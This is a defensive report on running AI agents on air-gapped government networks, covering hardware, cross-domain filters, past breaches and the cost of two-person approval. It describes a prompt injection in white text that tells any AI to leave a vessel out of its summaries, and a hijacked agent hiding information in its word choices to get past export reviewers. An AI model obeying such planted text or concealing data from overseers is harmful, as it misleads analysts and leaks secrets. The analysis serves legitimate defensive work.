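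*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares how well people and AI agents work out how unfamiliar software functions, and it groups downloadable models by the equipment they need. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, runs on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most AI models use. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, needs several GPUs. The largest models in the comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, need a large installation of specialized chips. Agent A would also have to serve many analysts at once, so the agency would need more equipment than loading one copy of the model requires.

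Agent A has to find a file before summarizing it. Search systems for language models usually use a smaller model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Google's cleared components include such models, along with tools that transcribe scanned pages and recorded speech and translate between languages. Agent A needs all of these to work with intercepted messages and captured documents. The search index is in effect another copy of the secrets, so it needs the same access rules as the files. Otherwise, a search can reveal that a file exists, or even what it contains, to someone who isn't allowed to open it.

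The agent's tools must work locally too. A tool that looks up a map, converts a currency or checks the spelling of a foreign name often calls a website, and on an isolated network it will fail or wait forever. The agency must replace such a tool or remove it from the agent's list, because the agent may guess the result when a tool doesn't work. Google's product includes a registry for the software packages that the tools need, and it scans software for known vulnerabilities. The scanner is only as current as its list of vulnerabilities, which, like every package, must be brought in through a controlled transfer.

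An agent on an isolated network can't use the outside services that many companies rely on to confirm who is logging in. The network needs its own directory of staff and their clearances, local certificates that machines use to verify one another's identity, and a safe place for encryption keys. If an analyst loses access to a file in the morning, the directory must show the change before the agent opens that file in the afternoon. The network also needs its own reliable clock, since approvals and credentials expire at set times.

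The two approvers have to work inside as well. They can't sign with their phones, because phones are generally banned in buildings that hold top secret files, but they can sign with a key on a smart card that never leaves the building. Emailed codes like those AWS uses would work only if the email system were also inside. The agency needs enough approvers with the right clearances on every shift, because it can't read the request to an outside expert over the phone.

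Agent A's logs record questions, search results and drafts, so they are as secret as the files. The agency should keep the logs on a separate machine that neither the agent nor its ordinary administrators can change. The agency's own staff must also read them, because the model's maker can't see from outside the network when something goes wrong.

Copying a hosted model's weights doesn't copy the safeguards around it. After the July incident, OpenAI tested how readily its models would break into computer systems during the same evaluation. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, that tendency fell more than a hundredfold in some comparisons. An agency that installs only the weights would have to supply its own instructions, filters and monitoring, and test them together. Running another model as a monitor uses some of the same scarce processors.

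Google's list of cleared components also includes gateways for outgoing traffic and links to other networks. Large isolated installations need these to connect their own parts, so the product stays air-gapped only if the customer never connects it to anything that leads outside.

### Downloadable and closed models

The agency can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose maker has published the weights, or have a company install a closed model on the agency's machines without publishing the weights. Both kinds can run behind an air gap.

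*Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026), about agents that help engineers plan electricity grids, lists the advantages of running a downloadable model locally. The utility controls its data, can work offline, doesn't depend on a provider and decides when the model changes. Control over model changes matters for agent A, because an agency that has spent months testing a model doesn't want it replaced without notice. The paper notes that the utility has to supply the computers and that such models may perform worse than the best closed ones on complex engineering tasks. Its own experiments used closed models in their makers' data centers, but it suggests that a future production system might do better with local ones.

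Open-weight models can be downloaded, but they can also be run on another company's servers. *Humans vs. Machines* ran its open-weight models through Together AI, a hosting company, and notes that the company may have reduced the precision of some. An agent that uses a hosted model sends its data outside the network, as it would with a closed model, and its users may not know exactly which version of the model they are getting.

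An organization can also train an open-weight model further on its own material. NVIDIA publishes a family of such models called Nemotron, and in June 2026 the software company Palantir announced a product that runs them in air-gapped environments. According to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies can train the models on their own data and own the resulting weights. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir unveils engine for deploying NVIDIA Nemotron* reports that the product collects records of how people use the model and trains it on them, so that it improves at their tasks. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that this removes the worry that an organization's knowledge will end up in the weights of somebody else's closed model.

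However, if agent A is trained on records of its use by analysts with access to a closely held operation, details of that operation may end up in the weights. The agent could then repeat them to an analyst who isn't cleared for the operation. File permissions can't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need to open a file. Palantir lists explicit data authorization and customer-specific isolation among the product's features, but isolating customers from each other doesn't separate analysts within one agency. The agency could leave its most sensitive work out of the training data or train separate models for separate groups.

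Closed models used to be available only from their makers' data centers, but some can now run on customers' own machines. Google supplies its Gemini models this way, with an air-gapped option. Microsoft offers large models for fully disconnected sites to "qualified customers", according to Phillips, and promises to support their installation and updates. The customer may get a stronger model than it could download, and it has a company responsible for making the model work. But outside researchers can't examine the weights, and the customer depends on the maker for new versions and on the terms of a contract.

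An air gap doesn't remove an agent's dependence on the company that supplies its model, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for all lawful purposes, and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael thought that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. Agent A's builders can prepare for such a change by keeping its tools, files and access rules separate from the model, but they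 would still have to retest the whole agent with a new one.

### What governments have deployed

In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks are at Impact Level 6, which covers data up to secret, and the more restricted Impact Level 7. The stated purposes are to combine data, improve understanding of a situation and help people make decisions. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), this leaves unclear how the military will use the tools.

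The same release reports that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, which runs on an unclassified network. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that the platform had 1.7 million users by September, about half a million of them heavy users. James Mazol, a senior research official, said the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top secret networks and to its special access programs, which restrict participation even further. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, warned at the same conference that there was not enough computing capacity.

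Even the department's count of unclassified agents may be too high. One official told Vincent, "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents." An API lets one program use another, and without it a model can't easily act on an inbox or a database. Yet the department was teaching sailors to build agents on the platform that summer. The most likely explanation is that its count includes assistants with saved instructions that answer questions but operate few tools or none. If so, many of the agents it counts aren't agents in the sense used here.

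Google's agents for the Pentagon also started on unclassified networks. When they were introduced in March 2026, Michael said that secret and top secret networks would come later and that talks with Google about this were under way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). Google's air-gapped cloud was already authorized to host secret and top secret work for the American intelligence agencies, according to Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*. Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* says that agencies can use this cloud to build agents for office procedures, programming and cybersecurity, but it doesn't show that anyone has built them.

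Palantir and NVIDIA are similarly vague about agents, and neither describes a particular one, the actions it may take or who approves them. NVIDIA mentions food safety and highway maintenance as areas where AI could help the government, and Karp said that many American clients, including some that support critical infrastructure, were already using the models. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to combine battlefield information, does run commercial models on classified networks, but Michael's remarks about it concern which models its users prefer.

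Three Singaporean government bodies, including the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, are among the early users of Gemini on customers' own machines, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. The clearest public case of an agent behind an air gap is smaller. In the conference talk *AI in the Dark*, Gheorghe-Roman (2026) described how the defence software company Systematic took an AI agent from a demonstration to daily use on an air-gapped defence network. The difficulties included the limited performance of local models and getting tools to work without outside services.

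The public record shows models on classified networks, plans to run agents on them, and at least one agent working on an isolated defence network. Governments have good reason not to publish more, and agents like agent A may be common. But outsiders cannot yet judge how well these agents perform or whether two people approve their actions.

### The dangers that stay inside

An air gap does not stop someone at the keyboard from reading data. Anand Kashyap, writing for Federal News Network, points out that an administrator of an isolated system can often read whatever the model is processing, because data that is encrypted on disk and in transit is normally unencrypted in memory while the computer works on it. Inspecting the system is part of the administrator's job, so this requires no break-in. An attacker with an administrator's stolen password could do the same.

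Kashyap, who heads Fortanix, a security company with an interest in the subject, recommends processors with trusted execution environments, protected areas in which data stays encrypted in memory. The chip also produces a signed report of which software is running there, and the agency can check this report before releasing any secret to that software. These processors would be a sensible addition for agent A, whose memory may contain passages from the agency's most sensitive files. The protection depends on the chip having no flaws, and it does not stop an authorized analyst from misusing the agent's answers.

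Wrong answers can become harder to catch on an isolated network. Gheorghe-Roman notes that a team there can't respond to a model's made-up answers by switching to another online model. Agent A also can't check facts against current outside sources, and its own files may be out of date. If shipping records were last transferred ten days ago, it may report that a vessel is in port when it left last week. Each summary should therefore give the date of the newest record it uses, so that the analyst knows how current the information is.

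An agent can do harm inside the network without an outside connection. Agent A could delete an index, overwrite a colleague's draft or fill the storage that other systems depend on. The agency can limit this by dividing the isolated network. Agent A's machine might reach only the file store, the gateway and the log, with no route to the payroll system or the building's door locks. These barriers can't stop an action that the agent is allowed to take, such as a wrong dose from agent B that both approvers have signed.

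## Moving data in and out of an isolated network

Agent A's files start going out of date once the agency isolates the network, so somebody has to bring in new reports, software updates, lists of known vulnerabilities and eventually a new model. Some of the agent's summaries also have to reach people outside. Every transfer is an exception to the isolation, and attackers and insiders who defeated air gaps have mostly done so through these exceptions.

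### Three routes

The simplest route is removable media, such as a USB drive that a person carries across. In a careful import, a clerk copies the report onto a drive that the agency bought and registered. At a scanning station that belongs to neither network, software checks the drive for malware and for active content, meaning anything in a file that can run, such as a spreadsheet macro. The clerk copies the files that pass onto the isolated network and logs the transfer. *Data transfers* (2026), a chapter of the Australian government's security manual, requires organizations to run this scan and to quarantine any file that fails until someone has reviewed it.

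A drive connects the two sides only briefly, so it gives an attacker fewer opportunities than a permanent link. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) that passing a drive between two systems effectively bridges the air gap. Scanners are best at detecting known malware. And unless the isolated machine is blocked from writing to drives, a drive used to bring in a report can also carry secrets out.

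A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other, so no software setting can send anything back. Ordinary network connections depend on replies, so a computer on each side has to translate between normal traffic and a one-way stream that needs no replies.

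The sender therefore never learns what arrived. Suppose the agency sends agent A's 140-gigabyte model in 100 million blocks of 1,400 bytes. If one block in 100,000 gets lost, about 1,000 will be missing. If the sender transmits every block twice and losses are independent, the expected number missing falls to 0.01, so the model arrives complete about 99 times in 100. The receiver can check that the file is complete by comparing its hash with one that arrived separately.

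A one-way link doesn't inspect the data it carries. If it points inward, secrets can't leave through it, but malware can enter. If it points outward, commands can't enter through it, but secrets can leave. A network with such a link is no longer air-gapped in the strict sense.

A cross-domain solution adds inspection. It is an approved set of devices that passes data between networks of different classification, usually with one-way links inside it. According to the Australian guide, it blocks everything by default. A typical file goes through these steps:

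1. The system checks that the sender and the type of file are on its list of permitted ones.
2. It ends the network connection, decrypts the file and unpacks any files inside it.
3. It scans for malware.
4. It takes the file apart, discards whatever the format doesn't allow or the policy forbids, such as macros, and builds a clean copy.
5. It compares the copy with a description of what such a file should contain.
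6. It reads the classification label and, for exports, searches for forbidden keywords.
7. It passes the file, rejects it or holds it for a person, and logs the decision.

Imports and exports go through separate paths with different filters, because the main worry is malware for imports and leaks for exports. The guide also recommends dividing the administrators' duties so that no single person can alter every part of the system.

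Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) that no single appliance between two networks eliminates the risk. The NCSC assumes that attackers can find unknown flaws and combine several of them. The filters are an obvious target because they are complicated programs that constantly open hostile files. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* lists the use of AI to find weaknesses among the reasons for the new advice, which will gradually replace the NCSC's older import and export designs.

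| Route | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned removable media | Known malware and active content | New malware, harmful text, and secrets going out if the machine can write to the drive |
| One-way link | All traffic in the forbidden direction | Anything in the permitted direction |
| Cross-domain solution | Forbidden formats, active content, wrong labels, listed keywords | False statements, instructions in ordinary text, secrets that contain no listed keyword |

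### How isolated networks have failed

In 2008 an infected flash drive caused "a significant compromise" of the Pentagon's classified networks, as Daniel (2010) reported in *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, said someone in the Middle East had used a drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to remarks reproduced by CHDS, an American homeland security centre. Until then, Lynn said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". The Associated Press (2010) reported that the malware spread undetected on both kinds of network and created what Lynn called a "digital beachhead", from which data could be sent to servers under foreign control. This leaves open whether any secrets were taken.

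The Stuxnet malware, which security researchers discovered in 2010, reached the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, most likely on removable media. It made centrifuges run in ways that physically damaged them while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

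A two-person rule for transfers probably would not have stopped either attack. In 2008, a colleague watching the person with the drive would have seen someone copying files for work. A second person helps with imports only by making sure nobody skips the scan, and the scanner still has to recognize the malware.

The 2010 leak moved data in the other direction, out of SIPRNet. In chat messages cited by eWeek, Manning said the files left on a CD labelled as Lady Gaga music. A colleague assigned to check what went onto the disk would have had a good chance of noticing. The network was also much less closed than "isolated" suggests. Takai and Ferguson (2011), in *Joint Statement for the Record*, told the US Senate that it had between 400,000 and 500,000 users at about 2,000 locations, and that much of its data had few or no access controls.

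The Pentagon's internal studies found that units in the field relied too much on removable media and that the department had little ability to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks. According to Takai and Ferguson, the few SIPRNet machines that could still write to removable media after the leak worked under strict controls, such as designated kiosks that needed two people. The department was also installing software that reported every attempt to write to a drive, including failed attempts by machines without permission. The two controls are stronger together than alone, because the software records transfers that a careless or corrupt pair would let through.

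A recent Japanese case shows how ordinary the failures can be. In March 2024, during relief work after the Noto earthquake, a regional headquarters of Japan's army, the Ground Self-Defense Force, began using USB drives that had bypassed normal procurement. Cluley (2026) reports this in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*, citing an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei. Staff discovered malware in February 2025, after noticing that a computer was unusually slow.

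Mimura (2026) summarizes the findings the army published in September 2026, in a Japanese article whose title translates as *Malware-Infected USB Was Brought In by a Soldier*. The rules banned personal drives, yet the headquarters had entered the infected drive in its equipment register. Staff used it from April 2024, including on systems cut off from the internet, without running the virus check that the rules required at every use. Investigators could not establish where the drive came from.

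According to CyberInsider, Nikkei's leaked documents describe more than 50 affected computers, some of them used for classified command and control. The defence ministry says the malware was an old type that only copied itself, and that the ministry found no leak and no spread to connected systems. Both accounts could be right if Nikkei's number counts computers that people had plugged the drives into. The ministry has not confirmed the link to China that Nikkei reported. Even on the ministry's account, the safeguards failed for about ten months, and the malware was harmless only by luck.

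Owners of isolated networks seldom publish figures on how often malware turns up inside them. The closest recent evidence comes from drives in ordinary government offices. After the army case, Mie Prefecture in central Japan checked 12,357 USB drives that its staff used for work. Of these, 3,789 were the employees' own and 47 contained malware, according to Mimura's (2026) article on the prefecture's final report. Hayashi (2026) reported for ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site, that the malware was old and inactive and had done no damage. Japan's government then planned to survey USB drive use in all 1,788 local governments, Seo (2026) reported.

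An isolated network receives many drives, so the risk accumulates even at Mie's infection rate of 0.38 percent. If 200 drives arrive and each has that chance of carrying malware, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9962²⁰⁰, or about 53 percent. An agency can lower this by accepting only its own registered drives and having the machines reject all others. The Japanese case shows that the register must also record where each drive came from, which the army has now promised to do.

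### A report on its way in

Suppose an allied agency sends agent A's agency a 40-page report on shipping, as a word-processor file. The file contains a macro, some old comments and one paragraph in white text on a white background. The paragraph is an instruction for any AI system reading the report to leave a certain vessel out of its summaries. The ally unknowingly copied the paragraph from a website that an adversary controls.

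The cross-domain solution recognizes the sender and the file type. It removes the macro and the comments, then converts the rest to plain text, which keeps the information but not the parts of the format that can hide a program. The malware scanner finds nothing and the label is correct, so the report goes through. It still includes the white paragraph, which is now in black text like the rest.

These steps all worked as intended. They check for programs, forbidden formats and wrong labels, and the paragraph is well-formed English. The Australian guide predates the use of language models as agents and treats text as information for people to read, but agent A might treat any sentence as a command.

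The agency could add a filter that searches for sentences addressed to an AI system. It would catch crude attempts like this one, but an adversary can phrase the instruction as an editorial note or a plausible claim that the vessel has been scrapped. The filter would also block genuine material, since captured orders and technical manuals are full of instructions. Converting each page to an image and extracting the text from it removes anything a human reader couldn't see. This would have removed the paragraph in white text, but it wouldn't have worked if the text had been black.

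Since some instructions hidden in imported text will get through, the agency needs to limit what they can do. It should record where each passage came from, so that an analyst can see when a summary relies on outside text. It can also have a separate copy of the agent, with no access to secrets, summarize new material first. If adding one report changes the summary of this month's shipping a lot, somebody should read that report. A false claim that changes only one line would still be hard to notice.

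Software and models need different checks from documents, because a filter can't take a model apart and rebuild it from clean pieces without changing how it behaves. The agency can verify the maker's digital signature and compare the hash, which shows that nobody altered the file on the way. Neither check shows that the maker's file was harmless. New models and updates arrive far less often than documents and affect everything the agent does, so two people should approve each installation after the file is tested on a separate machine.

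### A summary on its way out

A week later, an analyst asks agent A for a two-page summary of the shipping data for the same ally. The safest rule is to give the summary the strictest label of any file the agent read while writing it. That rule depends on an accurate record of those files. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) describes the problem of search indexes that ignore access rights. With such an index, the secret may already be in the draft when the approvers receive it.

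The draft then goes through the export filter, and the gateway holds the filtered copy for two approvers, as it does for agent B's doses. The approvers should sign only after filtering, because a filter that rebuilds a file changes its hash, and earlier signatures would no longer match the file that leaves. The last device before the exit should only check the signatures and pass or block the file. The Australian guide similarly says the release process should verify that data has been through the filters.

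Australia's rules are less strict about who approves a transfer. *Data transfers* requires a "trustworthy source" to review, authorize and digitally sign everything that leaves a secret or top secret system. One source is enough, and it can be an approved service instead of a person. Staff must also check all transfer logs for these systems at least monthly, which can expose repeated theft but happens too late to prevent a one-time leak.

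Export is the natural place for two-person approval of an agent's work. Suppose agent A makes 5,000 searches a day and writes 200 summaries, ten of which are exported. Two people can read ten summaries properly, but not 200 summaries or 5,000 searches. Export is also hard to undo. The agency can restore a deleted draft or correct a bad summary inside the network, but it can't make an ally forget an informant's name. Any leak through this route must also get past the approvers, whether it began with an error, a hijacked agent or a dishonest analyst. Export approval doesn't stop an analyst who memorizes a secret and walks out.

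### Why fluent text is hard to clear

The export filter works best on fixed formats. A ship's position report might have five fields: the ship's number, its position, the time, a confidence level and the classification. Software can check each field against a list or range of allowed values and block the report if, for example, someone types a sentence into the time field.

A two-page summary has no such fields. The filter can find an informant's name if the name is on its list, but not "a relative of the harbour master who works nights", which may identify the same person. A reviewer needs to know the operation and how few people fit the description to recognize that. The Australian guide says that approvers must be knowledgeable about what they release. It also warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they can do worse when the data is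 wordier or arrives more often. An agent tends to increase both wordiness and frequency, since it can produce long, polished text all day.

A hijacked agent could also hide information in its choice of words. Suppose a 1,000-word summary has 100 places where either of two words would do. Those choices can carry 100 bits, enough to spell about 20 letters, and the text would still read normally. In the position report, if software has checked the other four fields against the original record, only the confidence level can carry hidden information. It has three possible values, so each report can hide at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the same 20 letters would take more than 60 reports. According to the guide, a filter handling complex data can reduce the capacity of such hidden channels but is unlikely to eliminate them.

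The agency can put most of what the ally needs from the shipping summary, such as names, dates and positions, into a table that software can check. The approvers can then concentrate on the few remaining sentences of judgment, each linked to the passages that support it. For the most sensitive exports, an analyst can rewrite those sentences without looking at the agent's wording. Rewriting destroys most patterns hidden in the choice of words, much as converting a file destroys a hidden program, but it doesn't remove a revealing fact that the analyst fails to recognize.

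One approver should know the operation and the other should know what the ally may receive, though each must still review the whole text.

### Plant data out, changes in by hand

Agent B handles few secrets, so the danger to the water plant comes from incoming data. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* points out that plants often contain old equipment. Malware that a modern office computer would resist may work on that equipment. The plant can move agent B off the control network and connect the two with a one-way link that only carries data out of the control network.

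Sensor readings then flow out to the agent, which proposes a dose as before, and two approvers sign it. The gateway has no path to the pumps, so an operator inside the plant reads the approved dose from a screen and enters it at the control panel. An attacker who takes over both the agent and the gateway still can't send the pumps a command, and has to get a harmful number past people. The control panel can also reject any dose outside a safe range. Ginter's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, on the website of a company that sells one-way hardware, notes that the NCSC document covers both such hardware and ways to make instructions from outside more abstract. The operator's entry is an example of the second approach, since a single number typed into a labelled field is about as abstract as an instruction can get.

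The gateway normally uses a hash to ensure that the action matches the approval, but it cannot do this when an operator enters the dose by hand. An operator who reads 2.4 may type 24, which the safe range would catch, or 2.6, which it would not. A colleague should therefore read the number back before the operator confirms it. The outward link carries the pump's actual setting along with the other readings, so the gateway can also compare that setting with the approved dose and raise an alarm within seconds if they differ.

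Agent B also has to detect when its data is out of date. If the link fails, nothing can request the missing data, and the last reading might stay on the screen as though it were current. The plant should send a time stamp every few seconds, and the gateway should reject any proposal based on readings older than a set limit. Malware that falsifies readings inside the plant, as Stuxnet did, would feed the same false data to the agent, the approvers and the gateway's comparison. A technician who tests a water sample by hand each shift gives the approvers one reading that doesn't come from the control system.

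Manual entry suits a plant that changes its dose a few times a day. If the dose needs adjusting every minute, the plant can instead use a simple automatic controller inside the control network, with agent B proposing only the target the controller should hold.

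## What the two measures cost in time, staff and capability

Two-person approval delays an agent's work and takes up reviewers' time. An air gap requires extra equipment and specialists, and usually leaves the agent with an older model and fewer tools. These burdens depend largely on how many actions need approval and how often the isolated network gets updates.

### How long a request waits

Suppose a storm muddies the river and agent B sends the gateway 8 requests an hour, at random times. An approver takes 6 minutes on average to check one, and so can handle 10 an hour. That sounds like enough, but requests sometimes arrive in bunches and some checks take much longer than 6 minutes. If checking times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare, the average time until one approver answers is

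1/(10 − 8) hours = 30 minutes.

The request waits behind earlier ones for 24 of those minutes, and the approver spends the other 6 on it. The 10 − 8 in the formula is the approver's spare capacity, so the delay rises steeply as that capacity runs out.

When two approvers work in parallel, the gateway has to wait for the slower answer. Queueing theorists call this a fork-join system, because each request splits into two tasks and leaves only when both are finished. Kemper and Mandjes (2011), in *Mean sojourn times in two-queue fork-join systems*, give the average delay for two equally fast approvers, a result that Nelson and Tantawi proved in 1988. Here it is

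(12 − r)/8 × 1/(10 − 8) hours,

where r is the share of time each approver is busy. With r = 0.8, the first factor is 1.4 and the delay is 42 minutes.

The first factor can also be written as 1.5 − r/8. If the two approvers' delays were unrelated, the first answer would take 15 minutes on average and the second another 30, for a total of 45 minutes, or 1.5 times the delay with one approver. The actual average is 3 minutes lower because both approvers receive the same requests, so their queues tend to be long at the same time.

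If the second approver sees a request only after the first has signed it, the two delays add up to 60 minutes.

| Requests | One approver | Two in parallel | Two in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 a day | 7 minutes | 11 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 4 an hour | 10 minutes | 14.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 8 an hour | 30 minutes | 42 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 9 an hour | 60 minutes | 83 minutes | 120 minutes |

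Increasing the load from 8 requests an hour to 9 nearly doubles the delay. At 10 an hour the queue keeps growing, so the delay has no stable average. Wrongful refusals can push a plant toward that point. If agent B resubmits the roughly 10 percent of good requests that a pair of approvers might refuse, 8 requests an hour become almost 9, and each attempt takes about 73 minutes.

Some requests take much longer than average. At 8 requests an hour, between 14 and 25 percent of those sent to two approvers working in parallel would take more than an hour, which is long enough for the readings used to set a dose to change.

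The formula is exact only for exponential checking times and equally fast approvers. Kemper and Mandjes found that 1.5 times the delay with one approver is a good approximation for many other distributions. When one approver is much busier than the other, the busier one largely determines the delay. Uneven checking times also lengthen the queue. If every check took exactly 6 minutes, the average delay at 8 requests an hour would fall to 18 minutes, and a second approver would add no delay because both would always finish together. A standard screen that makes checking times more uniform therefore reduces the delay even if the average check takes just as long.

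The plant can shorten the delay by hurrying its approvers or by sending them fewer requests. Cutting the average check from 6 minutes to 5 reduces the delay for a parallel pair from 42 minutes to 21. Halving the check to 3 minutes would reduce the delay to about 7 minutes, but approvers with half the time will probably miss more. Halving the number of requests instead reduces the delay to 14.5 minutes, and a standing grant for routine adjustments may remove that many requests without making anyone read faster.

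### Two seats around the clock

These delays apply only if both approvers are always on duty. A week has 168 hours, so covering one seat takes 168/40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and covering two takes 8.4. If holidays, illness and training take up eight weeks of each person's year, the total rises to about 10. This excludes the operator who acts as requester, whom the plant probably employs already.

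Most of this money pays for people to be available. At 8 requests an hour, two seats require 15 minutes of paid time per request, 12 of them for checking. At the 40 requests a day assumed earlier for agent B, they require 72 minutes per request, and checking still takes only 12. Approvers can do other work in the other 60 minutes, as long as they can drop it when a request arrives.

Even the 12 minutes may be more than the agent saves. If a chemist can work out and set a dose in 10 minutes, using the agent and two approvers takes more human time than doing the job by hand. The plant would then need another reason to use the agent, such as monitoring the sensors all night.

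A small plant with three qualified people can't staff two seats around the clock. Together they work 120 hours a week, and the two seats need 336. Four such plants could share a pair of seats if each provided the equivalent of 2.1 full-time people, before allowing for leave. With 40 requests a day from each plant, the average delay would be about 25 minutes instead of 11. The shared approvers would also know each plant less well, so they could miss more bad doses.

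Putting more approvers on duty also shortens the queue. With four on duty and two drawn at random for each request, each request would take about 15 minutes at a rate of 8 an hour. Halving the number of requests would achieve almost the same time without the additional 8.4 people this option needs.

Two-person rules for administrators create a similar burden. At NSA sites with only one administrator, a strict rule meant hiring a second, sending one in, or managing the site remotely.

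### How long people wait in practice

Few organizations publish how long their agents wait for two approvals. The most comparable large body of evidence is on code review in programming, where a second person commonly reviews each change before it takes effect.

Those reviews take far longer than 42 minutes. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that research at AMD, Google and Microsoft converges on about 24 hours, and that developers at Meta begin to consider a review slow after about the same time. Linux contributors may wait more than a week in busy periods. In a Microsoft study cited by *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022), response time was the main complaint about reviews.

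The difference comes mostly from staffing. Code reviewers have their own programs to write, so they look at other people's changes when they find time. A plant that asks two busy chemists to approve doses between other duties should expect delays of hours, even if each check is short.

Formal approval by outsiders appears to be especially slow. DORA, a research group that is now part of Google, surveys people who build and run software. Its *Accelerate* (2019) found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if a senior manager or an outside board had to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that such approval reduced the share of changes that failed. Teams that waited for approvals also tended to release larger batches less often, and errors in a large batch do more damage. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a 2018 book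 by DORA's founders, which concluded that approval by an outside body was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

DORA's figures are correlations from a survey, so they may reflect organizations adding approvals because their software keeps failing. The failure rate also counts how often changes go wrong, so a rule that prevented one disaster in ten years would hardly affect it. Unlike a dose of chlorine, most software changes can also be reversed.

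The findings are also compatible with two-person approval. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by a colleague, so that no one person controls a change from start to finish, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It criticises review by people too far from the work to understand it, and rules that treat every change alike. Respondents with a clear understanding of their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group. For agent B, this favours choosing approvers who know the plant and keeping a short, written list of the actions that need their approval.

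*Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) examined GitHub projects that began automatically asking code owners to review changes to their code. The time needed to accept a change rose in 17.2 percent of the projects and fell in 18.2 percent. A request for review is weaker than a requirement for two signatures, but the result suggests that a gateway that chooses approvers automatically needn't add much delay.

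### When agents produce more than people can review

Agents add to the queue because they work faster than the people who check them. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analysed 1,110 survey comments from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025. Engineers often spent the time they saved writing code on checking it, and one described spending more time "babysitting the AI". Time saved by the author of a code change could also become extra work for its reviewer.

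The *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) from LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, compared 8.1 million proposed changes from 4,800 teams. At the 75th percentile, a change written by an agent waited 1,055 minutes, or almost 18 hours, before anyone started to review it, compared with 201 minutes for a change written without AI. Once a review began, the gap was much smaller, at 382 minutes against 252.

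The agents' changes were also larger (293 lines compared with 157) and often had no obvious owner. LinearB suggests both as possible reasons for the delay, but warns that its data show only correlation. If reviewers put off requests that look long or have no clear owner, short requests with a named requester should get answers sooner.

A growing backlog can also change how people review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. In the queueing example, doubling the load from 4 requests an hour to 8 would nearly triple the delay, and doubling it from 5 to 10 would make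 the queue grow without limit.

The company avoided that partly with more human review, but mostly by automating review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Changes labelled as AI-written still took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

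He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed, though they caution that this measure misses many defects. The case covers one company with generous AI budgets, and a business can accept a bug that a water plant can't. But it shows how an overloaded approval rule may fail. People stop reading or hand the reading to software, so the queue stays short and the rule appears to be working.

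### What it costs to hold fewer actions

Meta had a similar backlog. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year and agents accounted for more than 80 percent of the increase. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

Meta responded with RADAR, a system that looks for low-risk changes and approves them without waiting for a person. It combines fixed rules, a model that predicts each change's risk, an AI reviewer and automated tests. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. Median review time was 35 percent shorter than for changes reviewed by people. RADAR's changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, but this is weak evidence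 of the quality of its reviews, because RADAR was designed to pick the safest changes.

The risk model's accuracy limits this approach. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the model flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that would cause an incident. If agent B's gateway used such a score to choose which doses to hold, approvers would have a tenth of the work, but 40 percent of the bad doses would run without a human check. Even if the two approvers together missed only 1 percent of the bad doses they saw, 40.6 percent of all bad doses would still get through.

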